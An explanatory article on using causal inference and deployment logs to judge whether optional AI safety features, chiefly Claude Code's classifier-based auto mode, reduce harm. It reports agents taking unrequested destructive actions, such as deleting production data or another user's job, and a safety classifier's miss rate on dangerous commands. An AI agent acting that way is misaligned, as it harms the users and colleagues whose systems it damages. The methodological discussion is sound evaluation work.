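# Did a safety feature reduce harm? Estimating its effect from deployment logs when users choose whether to use it

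## The question, the data and a published example

Companies that sell AI systems often build in safety features, which are settings or mechanisms meant to reduce harm from the product. Many of these features are optional. A company that wants to know whether one of them works usually has a deployment log, which is a record of real use that includes settings, prompts, outputs, actions, flags and reports. The simplest way to use the log is to compare users who have the feature switched on with users who do not. Statisticians call such a study observational because the analyst sees who took the treatment, here the safety feature, but did not assign it. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies when such a comparison measures the effect of the treatment and when it mostly measures differences between the people.

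### Two studies of one feature

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of this kind for Claude Code, its coding agent, which uses a language model to edit files and run commands on a developer's machine. According to Anthropic's documentation, under manual approval the agent needs the developer's permission for most steps that would change a file, run a shell command or use the network. In "auto mode", another model, the classifier, does that check instead and blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode is the safety feature in this example, and users without it have manual approval.

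Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety pipeline had flagged for review, limited to accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session again on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured severity. A score of 0 meant a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file; 7 meant production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a production database; and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which let the analysts separate damage the user had ordered from damage the agent did with less direction.

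At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. There was a gap in the same direction at every severity level the company tested. Anthropic gave the percentages but not the number of sessions, so a reader cannot work out how large a gap chance alone might produce.

The company also ran a controlled study. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the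 classifier stopped 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

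The testers and the classifier reviewed the same commands, so differences between the commands can't explain the gap. This is strong evidence on the narrow question of which reviewer catches more planted commands. A possible explanation for the gap is that people stop reading prompts once they have seen enough of them. Consistent with this, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

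However, this test is weak evidence about harm in real use. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing of their own to lose. Each saw one dangerous command, and the vendor had deliberately chosen an obvious one. The test also didn't measure how often the agent proposes such commands in ordinary work, or how much more carefully developers check them when the database is their own.

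The flagged sessions come from ordinary work, and the graders looked for actual damage, but the comparison had no control over who used which mode. Anthropic's launch post from March 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, introduced the mode as a research preview for one subscription plan, and developers had to enable it themselves. At launch it also needed an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Auto mode became the default only in August, after the sessions in the comparison, so a developer or an administrator had decided to use it for each auto mode session in May or June.

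### Potential outcomes and the effects they define

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe how that decision affects the comparison. For a single session, let Z be 1 if it ran in auto mode and 0 if it ran under manual approval, and let Y be 1 if it contained serious harm that the user had not requested and 0 if it did not. The session has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the value Y would take in auto mode, and Y(0) is the value it would take under manual approval. The effect of auto mode on the session is Y(1) − Y(0), which is negative if the feature prevented harm.

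A real session runs once, in one mode, so the log contains one of the two values and never both. The tester study escaped this problem because the same command could go to a person and to the classifier, and the table above is in effect a count of both outcomes side by side. No deployment log can supply such a table. Analysts therefore give up on individual effects and estimate averages over groups. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out the main ones, writing E for an average:

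- The average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean difference in harm over a stated population, whether or not its members chose the feature. A company that is thinking of switching a feature on for everybody needs this number.
- The effect on adopters, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1], is the same mean taken only over those who have the feature on. Textbooks call it the effect on the treated. An adopter can be a user, an account or, as here, a session.
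- The subgroup effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], is the average effect among users with given recorded traits X, for example a certain subscription plan or length of experience. The literature calls it the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE.

The effect on adopters can differ a good deal from the average effect across all users. The average effect is the mean of the effect on adopters and the effect on everyone else, weighted by each group's share of the population. If the people who stand to gain most are also the ones who switch the feature on, the effect on adopters can be large while the average effect is small. A company that reports the effect on adopters as the average effect will then overstate what changing the default would do.

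### What a raw difference contains

The raw difference between the two modes is E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]. For adopters the harm in the log is Y(1), and for non-adopters it is Y(0), so the raw difference equals E[Y(1) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0]. Now subtract and add back one quantity that the log does not contain, E[Y(0) | Z = 1], the harm that adopters would have suffered without the feature:

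raw difference = {E[Y(1) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 1]} + {E[Y(0) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0]}

The left-hand bracket is the effect on adopters. The right-hand bracket is the difference in risk that the two groups would have had if nobody had used the feature. Ding calls this difference the selection bias, and without randomization it can be large.

In the Claude Code comparison, the raw difference is 2.4 − 6.3 = −3.9 percentage points. Let r be the percentage of the auto mode sessions that would have contained serious unrequested harm under manual approval. (This treats the flagged sessions as a fixed population, which is only approximately right, because the mode may affect which sessions the pipeline flags.) The effect on adopters is then 2.4 − r and the baseline difference is r − 6.3, and the two add up to −3.9 for any r. If r is 6.3, auto mode accounts for the whole gap. If r is 2.4, auto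 mode had no effect, and if r is below 2.4, it increased harm. The published percentages are compatible with all three cases.

The company's own advice is one reason to suspect that r was below 6.3. The launch post recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, and the August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A developer who followed this advice would use auto mode for other work but manually approve anything that touches a production database, where mistakes can cause the production-level damage that a severity of 7 stands for. Another reason is that auto mode does not support some older Claude models, so sessions with those models could not appear in the auto mode data. If older models make more mistakes, that alone would raise the figure for manual approval.

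Other differences have the opposite effect. People may choose auto mode for large tasks that run for hours, which offer more chances of damage under either mode. Experienced users also hand over more control in general. The Decoder reports that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and that the share rises with experience. Baseline differences are not unusual in software. Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) cites a study in which developers who used the coding assistant Copilot had been more active than non-users even before it was introduced.

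For some features, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT is an optional setting that protects against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to make the model leak a user's data. It limits web browsing to cached pages and disables several tools that make outside connections. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as intended for people with higher security needs, such as executives or security teams at prominent organizations, and "not necessary for most users." People with personal accounts have also been able to turn it on since June 2026, and OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, explains how to turn it off for a single chat. If attackers target executives more than other people, adopters would be at higher risk than non-adopters if nobody had the feature,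 and perhaps even when adopters use it. A raw comparison could then show more leaks among adopters even if Lockdown Mode had prevented most of the leaks they would otherwise have had.

Even the direction of the selection bias is hard to guess when families choose whether to use a feature. ChatGPT's parental controls require a parent and a teenager to link their accounts, with one inviting and the other accepting. The parents who do this may be the most attentive ones, whose children were at low risk anyway, or they may be parents who are already worried about something. OpenAI's *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025) explains that parents can also opt the teenager out of model training. An analysis that, like Anthropic's, used only accounts that share their data for training would miss those families. Trusted Contact, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026),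 raises a similar problem for adults. A user nominates a friend or relative whom OpenAI may notify of serious concerns about self-harm, and people who have reason to fear a crisis may well be the most likely to sign up.

### Comparing like with like

Randomization would solve these problems. If a coin toss had decided the mode of each session, the mode would have been unrelated to Y(1) and Y(0). The baseline difference would then be zero on average, and the raw difference would estimate both the average effect and the effect on adopters. Random assignment balances, on average, every trait related to harm, including those nobody recorded.

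When users choose, the analyst has to deal with confounders, traits that influence both the choice of the feature and the risk of harm. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) gives the example of job training: trained workers may earn more than untrained ones because the training helped, or because they were abler before it began. If the log records the confounder, there is a remedy. Suppose it shows whether a session touched a production system. The analyst can compare auto mode with manual approval among the sessions that did, make the same comparison among those that did not, and average the two differences according to how common each sort of session is overall. For recorded traits X in general:

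average effect = Σₓ {E[Y | Z = 1, X = x] − E[Y | Z = 0, X = x]} · P(X = x)

The raw difference is misleading because it weights the harm rates for auto mode by the mix of sessions in auto mode, and the harm rates for manual approval by the mix of sessions under manual approval. The formula weights both by the same mix.

It gives the right answer only under unconfoundedness, the assumption that among users with the same recorded traits, adoption is unrelated to the harm they would suffer with or without the feature. In symbols, {Y(1), Y(0)} is independent of Z given X. A single hidden confounder, an unrecorded trait that influences both adoption and risk, violates the assumption. In Claude Code this might be how careful a developer is, or whether they know that the machine holds important passwords. Ding calls the assumption "fundamentally untestable." It is partly about what adopters would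 have suffered without the feature, which no log contains, however many sessions it covers.

Researchers have long disputed how much this matters in practice, and job training is again the standard case. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used observational data to try to reproduce the result of a randomized experiment on a training program. Ding recounts that many of the usual methods gave quite different answers from the experiment. Dehejia and Wahba reanalyzed the data in 1999 with methods from causal inference and came close to the experimental result. So adjustment can work, but researchers needed the experiment to know which adjusted estimates to believe, and a company with only a log has no such check.

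Even ten recorded yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations, too many to compare one by one. The usual solution is the propensity score, e(x) = P(Z = 1 | X = x), which is the probability that a user adopts the feature given their recorded traits. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) showed in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* that adjusting for this score alone is enough to remove the bias due to all the observed traits.

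Sessions with a score of 0.3 may differ in plan, model and task, but each had a 30% chance of running in auto mode, so their traits don't help predict which of them did. Within this group, adopters and non-adopters therefore have the same mix of recorded traits. The analyst fits a model that predicts adoption, sorts the sessions by their estimated score, divides them into groups, compares harm between adopters and non-adopters within each group and averages the results. Rosenbaum and Rubin suggested five groups, which removes much of the bias in many settings. With fewer groups, dissimilar sessions are compared, and with very many, some groups contain only adopters or only non-adopters. The method doesn't adjust for traits missing from the log.

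The last requirement, overlap, is that every kind of user in the study must include both adopters and non-adopters. *Variance Reduction for Causal Inference* (2021) writes this as 0 < e(X) < 1, where e(X) is the propensity score. In Claude Code, the score is 0 for sessions with a model that auto mode does not support and for sessions in an organization whose administrator has turned the mode off. It must be close to 1 at Garner Health, which made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Sessions like these have no suitable comparisons. The analyst can leave them out and make a narrower claim, or use a statistical model to extrapolate from other sessions, which may not be accurate.

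The effect of a protection is also hard to estimate when it is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users whom the system estimates to be under 18 get the teen version automatically. This removes the bias that comes from users choosing the version themselves, but it leaves few teenagers without it to serve as a comparison.

The question is when data like Anthropic's flagged sessions can support the claim that "the feature reduced harm for these users." Read literally, the claim is about the effect on adopters, or about a subgroup effect if the company has a particular kind of user in mind. Either way, it depends on an estimate of the harm those users would have suffered without the feature. The 6.3% from the manually approved sessions is a good estimate of that harm only if the sessions in the two modes were alike in everything else that affects harm,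 and if the log was equally likely to catch harm in both.

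## Defining the comparison before looking at outcomes

Before adjusting for recorded traits, the analyst has to choose which groups to compare and when to start counting harm. Poor choices can produce a false effect even if the log records every confounder. Epidemiologists met this problem when they used health records and insurance claims to study medicines, and many now use target trial emulation. In this method, the analyst writes down the randomized experiment that would answer the question, called the target trial, and then copies each part as closely as the data allow.

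### The target trial

Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, list seven parts that the protocol of such a trial should cover. The table fills them in for auto mode with an invented example, not a protocol that Anthropic used.

| Part | Target trial | Copy in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Active accounts that have never used auto mode, run a supported model and are free to choose | The same, checked on the start date |
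| Strategies | Turn on auto mode now and keep it on, or stay with manual approval | Accounts that turn it on that day, and accounts that do not |
| Assignment | Coin toss | The user's choice, with adjustment for traits recorded before the start date |
| Follow-up | From the coin toss to the first serious harm, the closure of the account or day 90 | The same, from the start date |
| Outcome | An action of severity 7 or above that the user did not request | The same, as graded from logged sessions |
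| Effect of interest | Effect of turning the feature on, and of keeping it on | The same |
| Analysis | Compare 90-day risk between the groups | The same, after adjustment |

The outcome needs careful wording because a developer who clicks "approve" on a destructive command under manual approval has in a sense asked for it. If graders treat that click as a request, they will leave out much of the harm in manual sessions but still count the same command in auto mode. Graders should also not know which mode a session used, although the transcript may reveal it. Hernán and Robins describe a similar problem in medicine, where doctors may look harder for breast cancer in women they know are taking hormones. The length of follow-up is a compromise. A 90-day period may be too short to catch the misuse of a leaked password, but a longer one gives users more time to change their settings.

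*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) describes RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tested this approach by emulating 32 clinical trials, and that registered its protocols before the analysis. The correlation between the emulated and randomized results was 0.82 overall, 0.93 where the data allowed a close copy of the trial, and 0.53 where they did not, though the researchers made that split only after seeing the results. A company should therefore expect an emulation to be much less reliable if its log lacks the data for an important part of the protocol.

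### When follow-up starts

In a randomized trial, researchers confirm that a person is eligible, assign the treatment and start counting outcomes at practically the same moment, called time zero. A log has no such moment, so the analyst has to choose one.

In an invented example, 1% of accounts are harmed every 30 days, the company suspends every harmed account, and the safety feature does nothing. A few users turn the feature on at day 30, and at day 90 an analyst compares them with everyone else. Suspended accounts cannot turn the feature on, so all the adopters went unharmed for the first 30 days. They could be harmed only in the remaining 60 days, and 1 − 0.99² = 2.0% of them were. The other users were at risk for all 90 days, and 1 − 0.99³ = 3.0% of them were harmed, so the feature appears to cut harm by a third even though it has no effect.

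The adopters' first 30 days are immortal time, a period of follow-up in which the outcome cannot occur because of how the analyst defined the groups. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) explains the problem with the question of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life, since winners had to live long enough to win.

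The bias grows as more people adopt. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 accounts suffer harm in the first 30 days, and half of the remaining 9,900 then adopt. The 5,050 non-adopters include all 100 accounts harmed early. Their harm rate over 90 days is now 3.9%, and the feature appears to cut harm in half. Dividing by the number of days at risk does not solve this, because the non-adopters' rate for the first 30 days is still nearly 2% (100 of 5,050), when every account faced a risk of 1%. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* (Morita, Matsuura and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pattern for a treatment with no effect.

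In this example, the solution is to start follow-up for both groups on day 30 and include only the 9,900 accounts that are still open. Harm over the next 60 days is then 2.0% in both groups. If users adopt the feature on different days, the analyst can match each adopter with an account that has not adopted it by that date and follow both from that date. Alternatively, the analyst can emulate a new trial every week and pool the results, with standard errors that allow for the same account appearing in several trials.

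These errors are common and can be large. Morita and colleagues compared Japanese patients who added a fibrate to their statin with patients who took only a statin. When they started follow-up for both groups at study entry, the fibrate appeared to reduce heart attacks and strokes, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 (a value below 1 favors the drug). When they matched the start dates, the ratio was 1.18. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change for a chemotherapy, from 0.56 to 1.12, and cites a survey of 200 drug studies in which over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero.

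It is also a mistake to include people who adopted the feature long before follow-up began. Hansford and colleagues describe an observational study of women already taking hormone therapy, which suggested that the therapy protected against heart disease. A later randomized trial found that it increased the risk. A reanalysis of the observational data found a similar increase when it compared women starting the therapy with women not starting it. The first analysis had missed many of the women whom the therapy harmed early on, because they were no longer current users. Similarly, the long-standing users of a safety feature may be the people it suited.

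Adoption after a scare biases the result in the opposite direction. In another invented case, accounts that have just had a near miss face a 3% risk of harm in the next 30 days, because they are in the middle of risky work, and all others face 1%. If 80% of adopters but only 5% of non-adopters have just had a near miss, harm will be 2.6% among adopters and 1.1% among non-adopters, so a useless feature appears to more than double harm. It looks even worse if the log records only the month of adoption and the analyst counts the whole month, since an incident that prompted the user to adopt would count as harm under the feature. Comparing adopters with their own past doesn't fix this, because their risk would probably have fallen anyway once the risky work was over.

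The near miss happened before adoption, so if the log records it, the analyst can compare adopters with non-adopters who had one at the same time. Otherwise, it is a hidden confounder. Time spent on a platform can also matter. Horta Ribeiro (2022), in *Comments on "Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms"*, objected that active users in a Twitter study had more chances to opt out.

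### Choosing the comparator

A better comparison group than never-adopters or later adopters is everyone eligible who had not adopted by time zero, whatever they did afterwards. Never-adopters can be identified only from later information, and in the example with suspensions, using it filled the group with accounts that suffered harm before they had a chance to adopt. Using only later adopters has the opposite problem. They may resemble the adopters in temperament, but each had to avoid suspension until they adopted, so none could have suffered harm before then.

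Analysts can also compare adopters with people who start using a different protection, such as a sandbox that isolates the agent from the rest of the machine. Her, Rouette and colleagues (2024), in *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*, recommend this where a suitable alternative exists. It reduces confounding by indication, the bias that arises when people take a medicine for a reason, such as being more seriously ill, that also affects the outcome. Two groups that both sought protection may be more alike, but comparing them shows whether auto mode is better than a sandbox, not whether it is better than no protection.

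The size of the effect, and even its sign, depends on what users would do without the feature. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), auto mode's classifier let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions collected from the company's own use. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Suppose an agent attempts 100 such actions. Without any review, all 100 go ahead, while in auto mode about 17 do, so the feature prevents about 83. A hypothetical developer who reads every prompt and catches 95 of the 100 would let only 5 through, so auto mode would let through about 12 more. Anthropic likewise calls the miss rate a substantial improvement over skipping permissions but "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

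For many users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no review. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The published figure of 6.3% covers only manually approved sessions. A comparison with bypassed sessions might well have shown a larger benefit. Manually approved sessions can also include unreviewed commands, because about half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, which may account for part of its effect.

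The protocol can deal with this by splitting accounts by the mode they used before time zero. It then compares accounts that move from bypass to auto mode with accounts that stay in bypass, and accounts that move from manual approval to auto mode with accounts that stay in manual approval. A company considering a new default can then average the two effects, weighting each by the number of users it would move from that mode.

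### Which traits to adjust for

Only traits recorded before time zero belong in the adjustment, because what a user does afterwards may be a result of the feature. Matching adopters and non-adopters on later session counts is an easy mistake to make, since busier accounts have more chances of harm. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, and Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). That difference may itself reflect who adopts. But if the feature does raise activity, an adopter with 60 sessions a month might have had only 40 without it, and matching them to a non-adopter with 60 would compare them with someone who was busier to begin with.

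Adjusting for later session counts also removes part of the effect. Suppose a hypothetical account would run 40 sessions a month under manual approval, with serious harm in 1% of them, and 60 sessions in auto mode, with serious harm in 0.8%. Harm per session falls by a fifth in auto mode, but harm per month rises from 0.40 to 0.48 incidents. A comparison at equal session counts would miss that rise. The analyst should adjust for the number of sessions in the month before time zero, which doesn't cause this problem.

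Even randomized experiments are vulnerable to this error. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres imagine a trial of whether a civics class increases voter turnout in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. The analyst controls for students' interest in politics after the class. The class raises interest among students who were open to it, so those who are still uninterested are less likely to vote than uninterested students who never took it. The class may then seem to reduce turnout. The authors reviewed 75 experimental studies in leading political science journals and found that 35 had adjusted for or selected on something the treatment could have affected.

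Selecting which data to keep can have the same effect as adjustment. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) gives the example of evaluating a policing program only in the communities that implemented it well. An analyst of deployment logs does the same by keeping only adopters who used the feature often, dropping accounts that closed before day 90, or analyzing only flagged sessions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows how comparing only survivors can make a good treatment look bad. If the treatment saves weak patients, its survivors will be weaker on average than those in the control group. A feature that saves careless users from incidents that would have closed their accounts could look bad for the same reason.

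### Switching on and off

Users can change modes at any time, even mid-session. The simplest approach is to keep each account in the group it belonged to at time zero, even if the user later changes modes. This estimates the effect of turning the feature on, which resembles the intention-to-treat effect in a trial. If most adopters turn the feature off after a week, the estimate will be close to zero even if the feature works well while it is on.

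*Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) recommends estimating the effect of keeping the feature on by counting each account only until it departs from its strategy. The accounts that remain are no longer typical, so the analyst weights each one by the inverse of its estimated probability of remaining. If accounts with a certain history had a 50% chance of remaining, each one that did counts twice. This works only if the log records everything that affects both whether users switch and their risk of harm.

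Some switches between modes are built into the feature. Auto mode falls back to manual approval when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and these may well be the sessions in which the agent is most likely to do damage. If the analyst counts the work after the fallback as manual approval, some of auto mode's riskiest work ends up in the comparison group. The definition of "using auto mode" should therefore include that work.

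A separate emulated trial can compare existing users who stop using the feature with those who continue. Hernán and Robins suggest this as a check on the original comparison. If harm appears to fall both when people start using the feature and when they stop, at least one of the two comparisons is probably unfair.

### Spillover, displacement and the unit of analysis

Writing the potential outcomes as Y(1) and Y(0) assumes that harm in one account depends only on that account's own setting. This assumption can easily fail when colleagues share a database or computing cluster. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user told the agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the one with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else. If auto mode blocks such an action, it may protect a colleague who uses manual approval. An analysis that records harm by victim would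 then find less harm among non-adopters and understate the benefit. Recording harm by the account whose agent caused it avoids this error.

A feature can also shift harm to unprotected sessions. Auto mode's classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to proceed must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Suppose auto mode blocks 100 harmful uploads and users repeat 30 of them under manual approval. Auto mode has prevented 70, but comparing sessions would count all 100 as prevented and add the 30 to the harm under manual approval. Commands that users run in a separate terminal may not appear in the log.

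The analyst should choose the unit with these effects in mind. Data on single actions can be used to measure how well the classifier recognizes danger, but not how often the agent attempts something dangerous or what it does after a block. Session data are closer to actual harm, but a developer may keep the riskiest sessions under manual approval. Total harm per account, across all modes, includes any harm that moves from one session to another. Comparing whole organizations also captures many of the effects on colleagues, but there are far fewer organizations than accounts, so the estimate is less precise. Sessions from the same account tend to be alike, so an analyst who uses sessions must allow for this in the standard errors.

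### What to fix in advance

An analyst who has already seen the harm figures can keep switching among these options, even unintentionally, until the result looks right. Writing the protocol first prevents this, but researchers often don't write one. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* reviewed 47 studies that emulated a target trial and found that 38% had not specified the trial's protocol. Under TARGET, a 2025 reporting guideline with a 21-item checklist, authors should state each part of the trial and how they emulated it in the data (*Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline*, 2026).

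For a safety feature, the protocol should state the severity threshold, how graders decide whether the user requested an action, and which subgroups will be analyzed. If an analyst tests 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level, a feature that does nothing will on average appear to have an effect in one of them.

The company should choose its negative-control outcomes at the same stage. These are outcomes that the feature cannot affect but that share the hidden causes of the harm, so a difference in them between adopters and non-adopters suggests hidden bias. An analyst who chose them after seeing the results might keep only those that show no difference.

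The analyst can also write the analysis code beforehand and test it on a copy of the log with the adoption labels shuffled at random. This exposes many programming errors without revealing the real result. The company can then save dated copies of the protocol and code, and report any later changes and the reasons for them alongside the estimate.

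## What deployment logs miss and how each gap shifts the result

Even with a good protocol, the analyst depends on the log to count the harm. The ratio between the two groups' harm rates will still be right if the log misses the same share of harm in both, but if the shares differ, the missing records can look like an effect of the feature. The shares can differ because the company reviewed only flagged sessions, because some users withheld or deleted their data or left the product, because the harm happened elsewhere, or because the model that graded the sessions made mistakes.

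### Flagged sessions

Anthropic's 6.3% and 2.4% are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged as well as how many harmful ones. The table shows an invented case with the same percentages, in which the pipeline flags every harmful session.

| Invented counts | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,500 |
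| Harmful flagged sessions | 63 | 60 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harmful sessions per 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Auto mode appears to cut harm by more than 60%, but harm per session is almost the same in both modes. The apparent benefit comes almost entirely from the difference in harmless flags, with 2,440 in auto mode and 937 under manual approval. This pattern could arise if blocked commands make a pipeline more likely to flag a session, since the classifier blocks many commands that users would have approved. Anthropic does not say what makes its pipeline flag a session or how many it flagged in each mode, so outsiders cannot tell whether something like this happened.

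The general relationship is:

harmful share of flagged sessions = harm per session × (share of harmful sessions flagged ÷ share of all sessions flagged)

The comparison is fair only if the ratio in parentheses is the same in both modes. In the table, the pipeline flags sessions 2.5 times as often in auto mode, which understates auto mode's harmful share by a factor of 2.5 relative to the other mode.

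The bias can also make a good feature look harmful. Suppose a feature cuts harmful sessions from 60 to 30 and prevents so many small mistakes that flagged sessions fall from 1,000 to 400. The harmful share of flagged sessions then rises from 6% to 7.5%.

Flagging is a collider, meaning a variable with two causes, which here are the mode and the harm. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that analysts can cause bias by adjusting for a collider, just as they can by failing to adjust for a confounder. Studying only the flagged sessions is a form of adjustment. In the classic example, Berkson's bias, two risk factors that are unrelated in the general population can appear negatively related among hospital patients, because a patient without one of them probably had some other reason to be admitted. Likewise, a block often explains why an auto mode session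 was flagged, whereas a flag under manual approval is more likely to mean that something went wrong. Adjusting for recorded traits does not remove this bias, because the mode itself changes which sessions the analyst sees.

To check for the problem, the company can compare flags per 1,000 sessions in each mode. In the invented case the rates are 10 and 25, so the analyst should not use the percentages. Equal rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the pipeline could still catch a larger share of the harm in one mode.

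### How vaccine researchers use a similar sample

Vaccine researchers also study people who enter the data because something seemed wrong. In the test-negative design, which works under certain conditions, they enroll patients who seek care for, say, a respiratory illness and test them all for influenza. They compare the odds of vaccination between those who test positive and those who test negative. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* gives vaccine effectiveness as 1 − OR, where OR is the ratio of these odds after adjustment for confounders.

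People who readily seek care are more likely to be vaccinated, to look after their health in other ways and to get tested when ill. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* explains that the test-negative design reduces these differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people by including only those who sought care and got tested, although some hidden bias can remain. Cautious users of an AI product may similarly be more likely both to switch on a safety feature and to report harm. If the harm data come from user reports, comparing reports of harm with other reports could offset some of that difference.

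The key assumption is that the vaccine has no effect on the other illnesses that cause the same symptoms. The equivalent assumption here is that auto mode has no effect on the number of harmless flagged sessions, which can easily be false. In the invented case above, harmful flagged sessions correspond to positive tests and harmless ones to negative tests. The odds ratio is (60/2,440) ÷ (63/937) = 0.37, which suggests that auto mode is 63% effective, when it actually reduces harm by about 5%. The estimate is too high because auto mode adds harmless flagged sessions, just as a vaccine that caused coughing would bring more vaccinated people without influenza to the clinic.

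The method works better if the comparison sessions were flagged for something the feature cannot affect. Suppose the pipeline also flags 200 sessions in each mode for abusive language in the user's opening message. The odds ratio is then (60/200) ÷ (63/200) = 0.95, which is correct. These sessions are a kind of negative control, which a later section covers in detail.

The rule for entering the sample should also be the same in both groups. In the standard influenza studies, clinics enroll patients who meet a fixed clinical definition, regardless of vaccination status. Likewise, an AI product's pipeline should not use the safety feature's own blocks or warnings to decide what to flag. Even then, the analysis covers only harm that can trigger a flag, just as the traditional design can measure protection against symptomatic infection but not against infection in general (*Test-Negative Designs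 with Multiple Testing Sources*). *The need for a clinical case definition in test-negative design studies* recommends re-examining the test-negative design for each new use, and notes that researchers applied it widely to COVID-19 vaccines before anyone had done so.

### Sampling the sessions nobody flagged

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions is a better solution because it requires no assumption about why the pipeline flags some sessions and not others. The company only has to know each session's chance of selection. If reviewers read 1 in 50 unflagged sessions, each harmful one they find counts as 50 in the estimate.

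In the invented case, manual approval has 99,000 unflagged sessions and auto mode has 97,500, so reviewers reading 2% of them would read 1,980 and 1,950. If they found two harmful sessions in each sample, the estimated totals would be 63 + 100 = 163 and 60 + 100 = 160, and most of the harm would have been in sessions that the pipeline missed. But an estimate based on two harmful sessions is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for harmful unflagged sessions in each mode would be about 12 to 360.

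The company can get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by sampling risky sessions more heavily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has sampled content this way at Pinterest every day for over a year. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, but is never zero. The estimate then divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, which corrects for the oversampling of risky items. Violations were 6 to 11 times as common in samples that used the risk score as in samples based on views alone.

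The risk score can be mediocre without biasing the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made it much worse in a simulation, the confidence interval became 63% wider but the bias stayed below 0.3%. Relying on the score too heavily also widens the interval. Very aggressive weighting made it almost three times as wide as moderate weighting did, because a few items with a tiny chance of selection dominated the result.

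### Withheld and deleted data

Random sampling covers only the sessions that the company may read. This restriction applied to Anthropic's comparison and to some of the largest studies of real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations uniformly from those they could use. They excluded users who do not allow their data to be used for model improvement, Temporary Chats, enterprise accounts and conversations with file attachments. They state that their rates mainly describe the traffic that remained after these exclusions.

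Such filtering can bias the estimate itself, as well as limit how widely it applies. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that this can happen in large health studies, because taking part can itself be a collider. In another invented case, half the accounts in each mode belong to careful users with a 1% risk of harm and half to careless users with a 3% risk, so the true rate is 2% in both modes. In auto mode, half of each kind of user shares data. Under manual approval, 20% of the careful users and 60% of the careless ones do. The analyst sees harm in 2.0% of auto mode accounts and 2.5% of manual ones, so auto mode appears to cut harm by a fifth even though it has no effect.

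If careless users had been three times as likely to share data in both modes, the analyst would have seen 2.5% in both. That rate would have been too high, but the comparison would have been correct. The comparison is biased when the modes differ in who shares data, and the direction of the bias depends on which users are missing from which mode.

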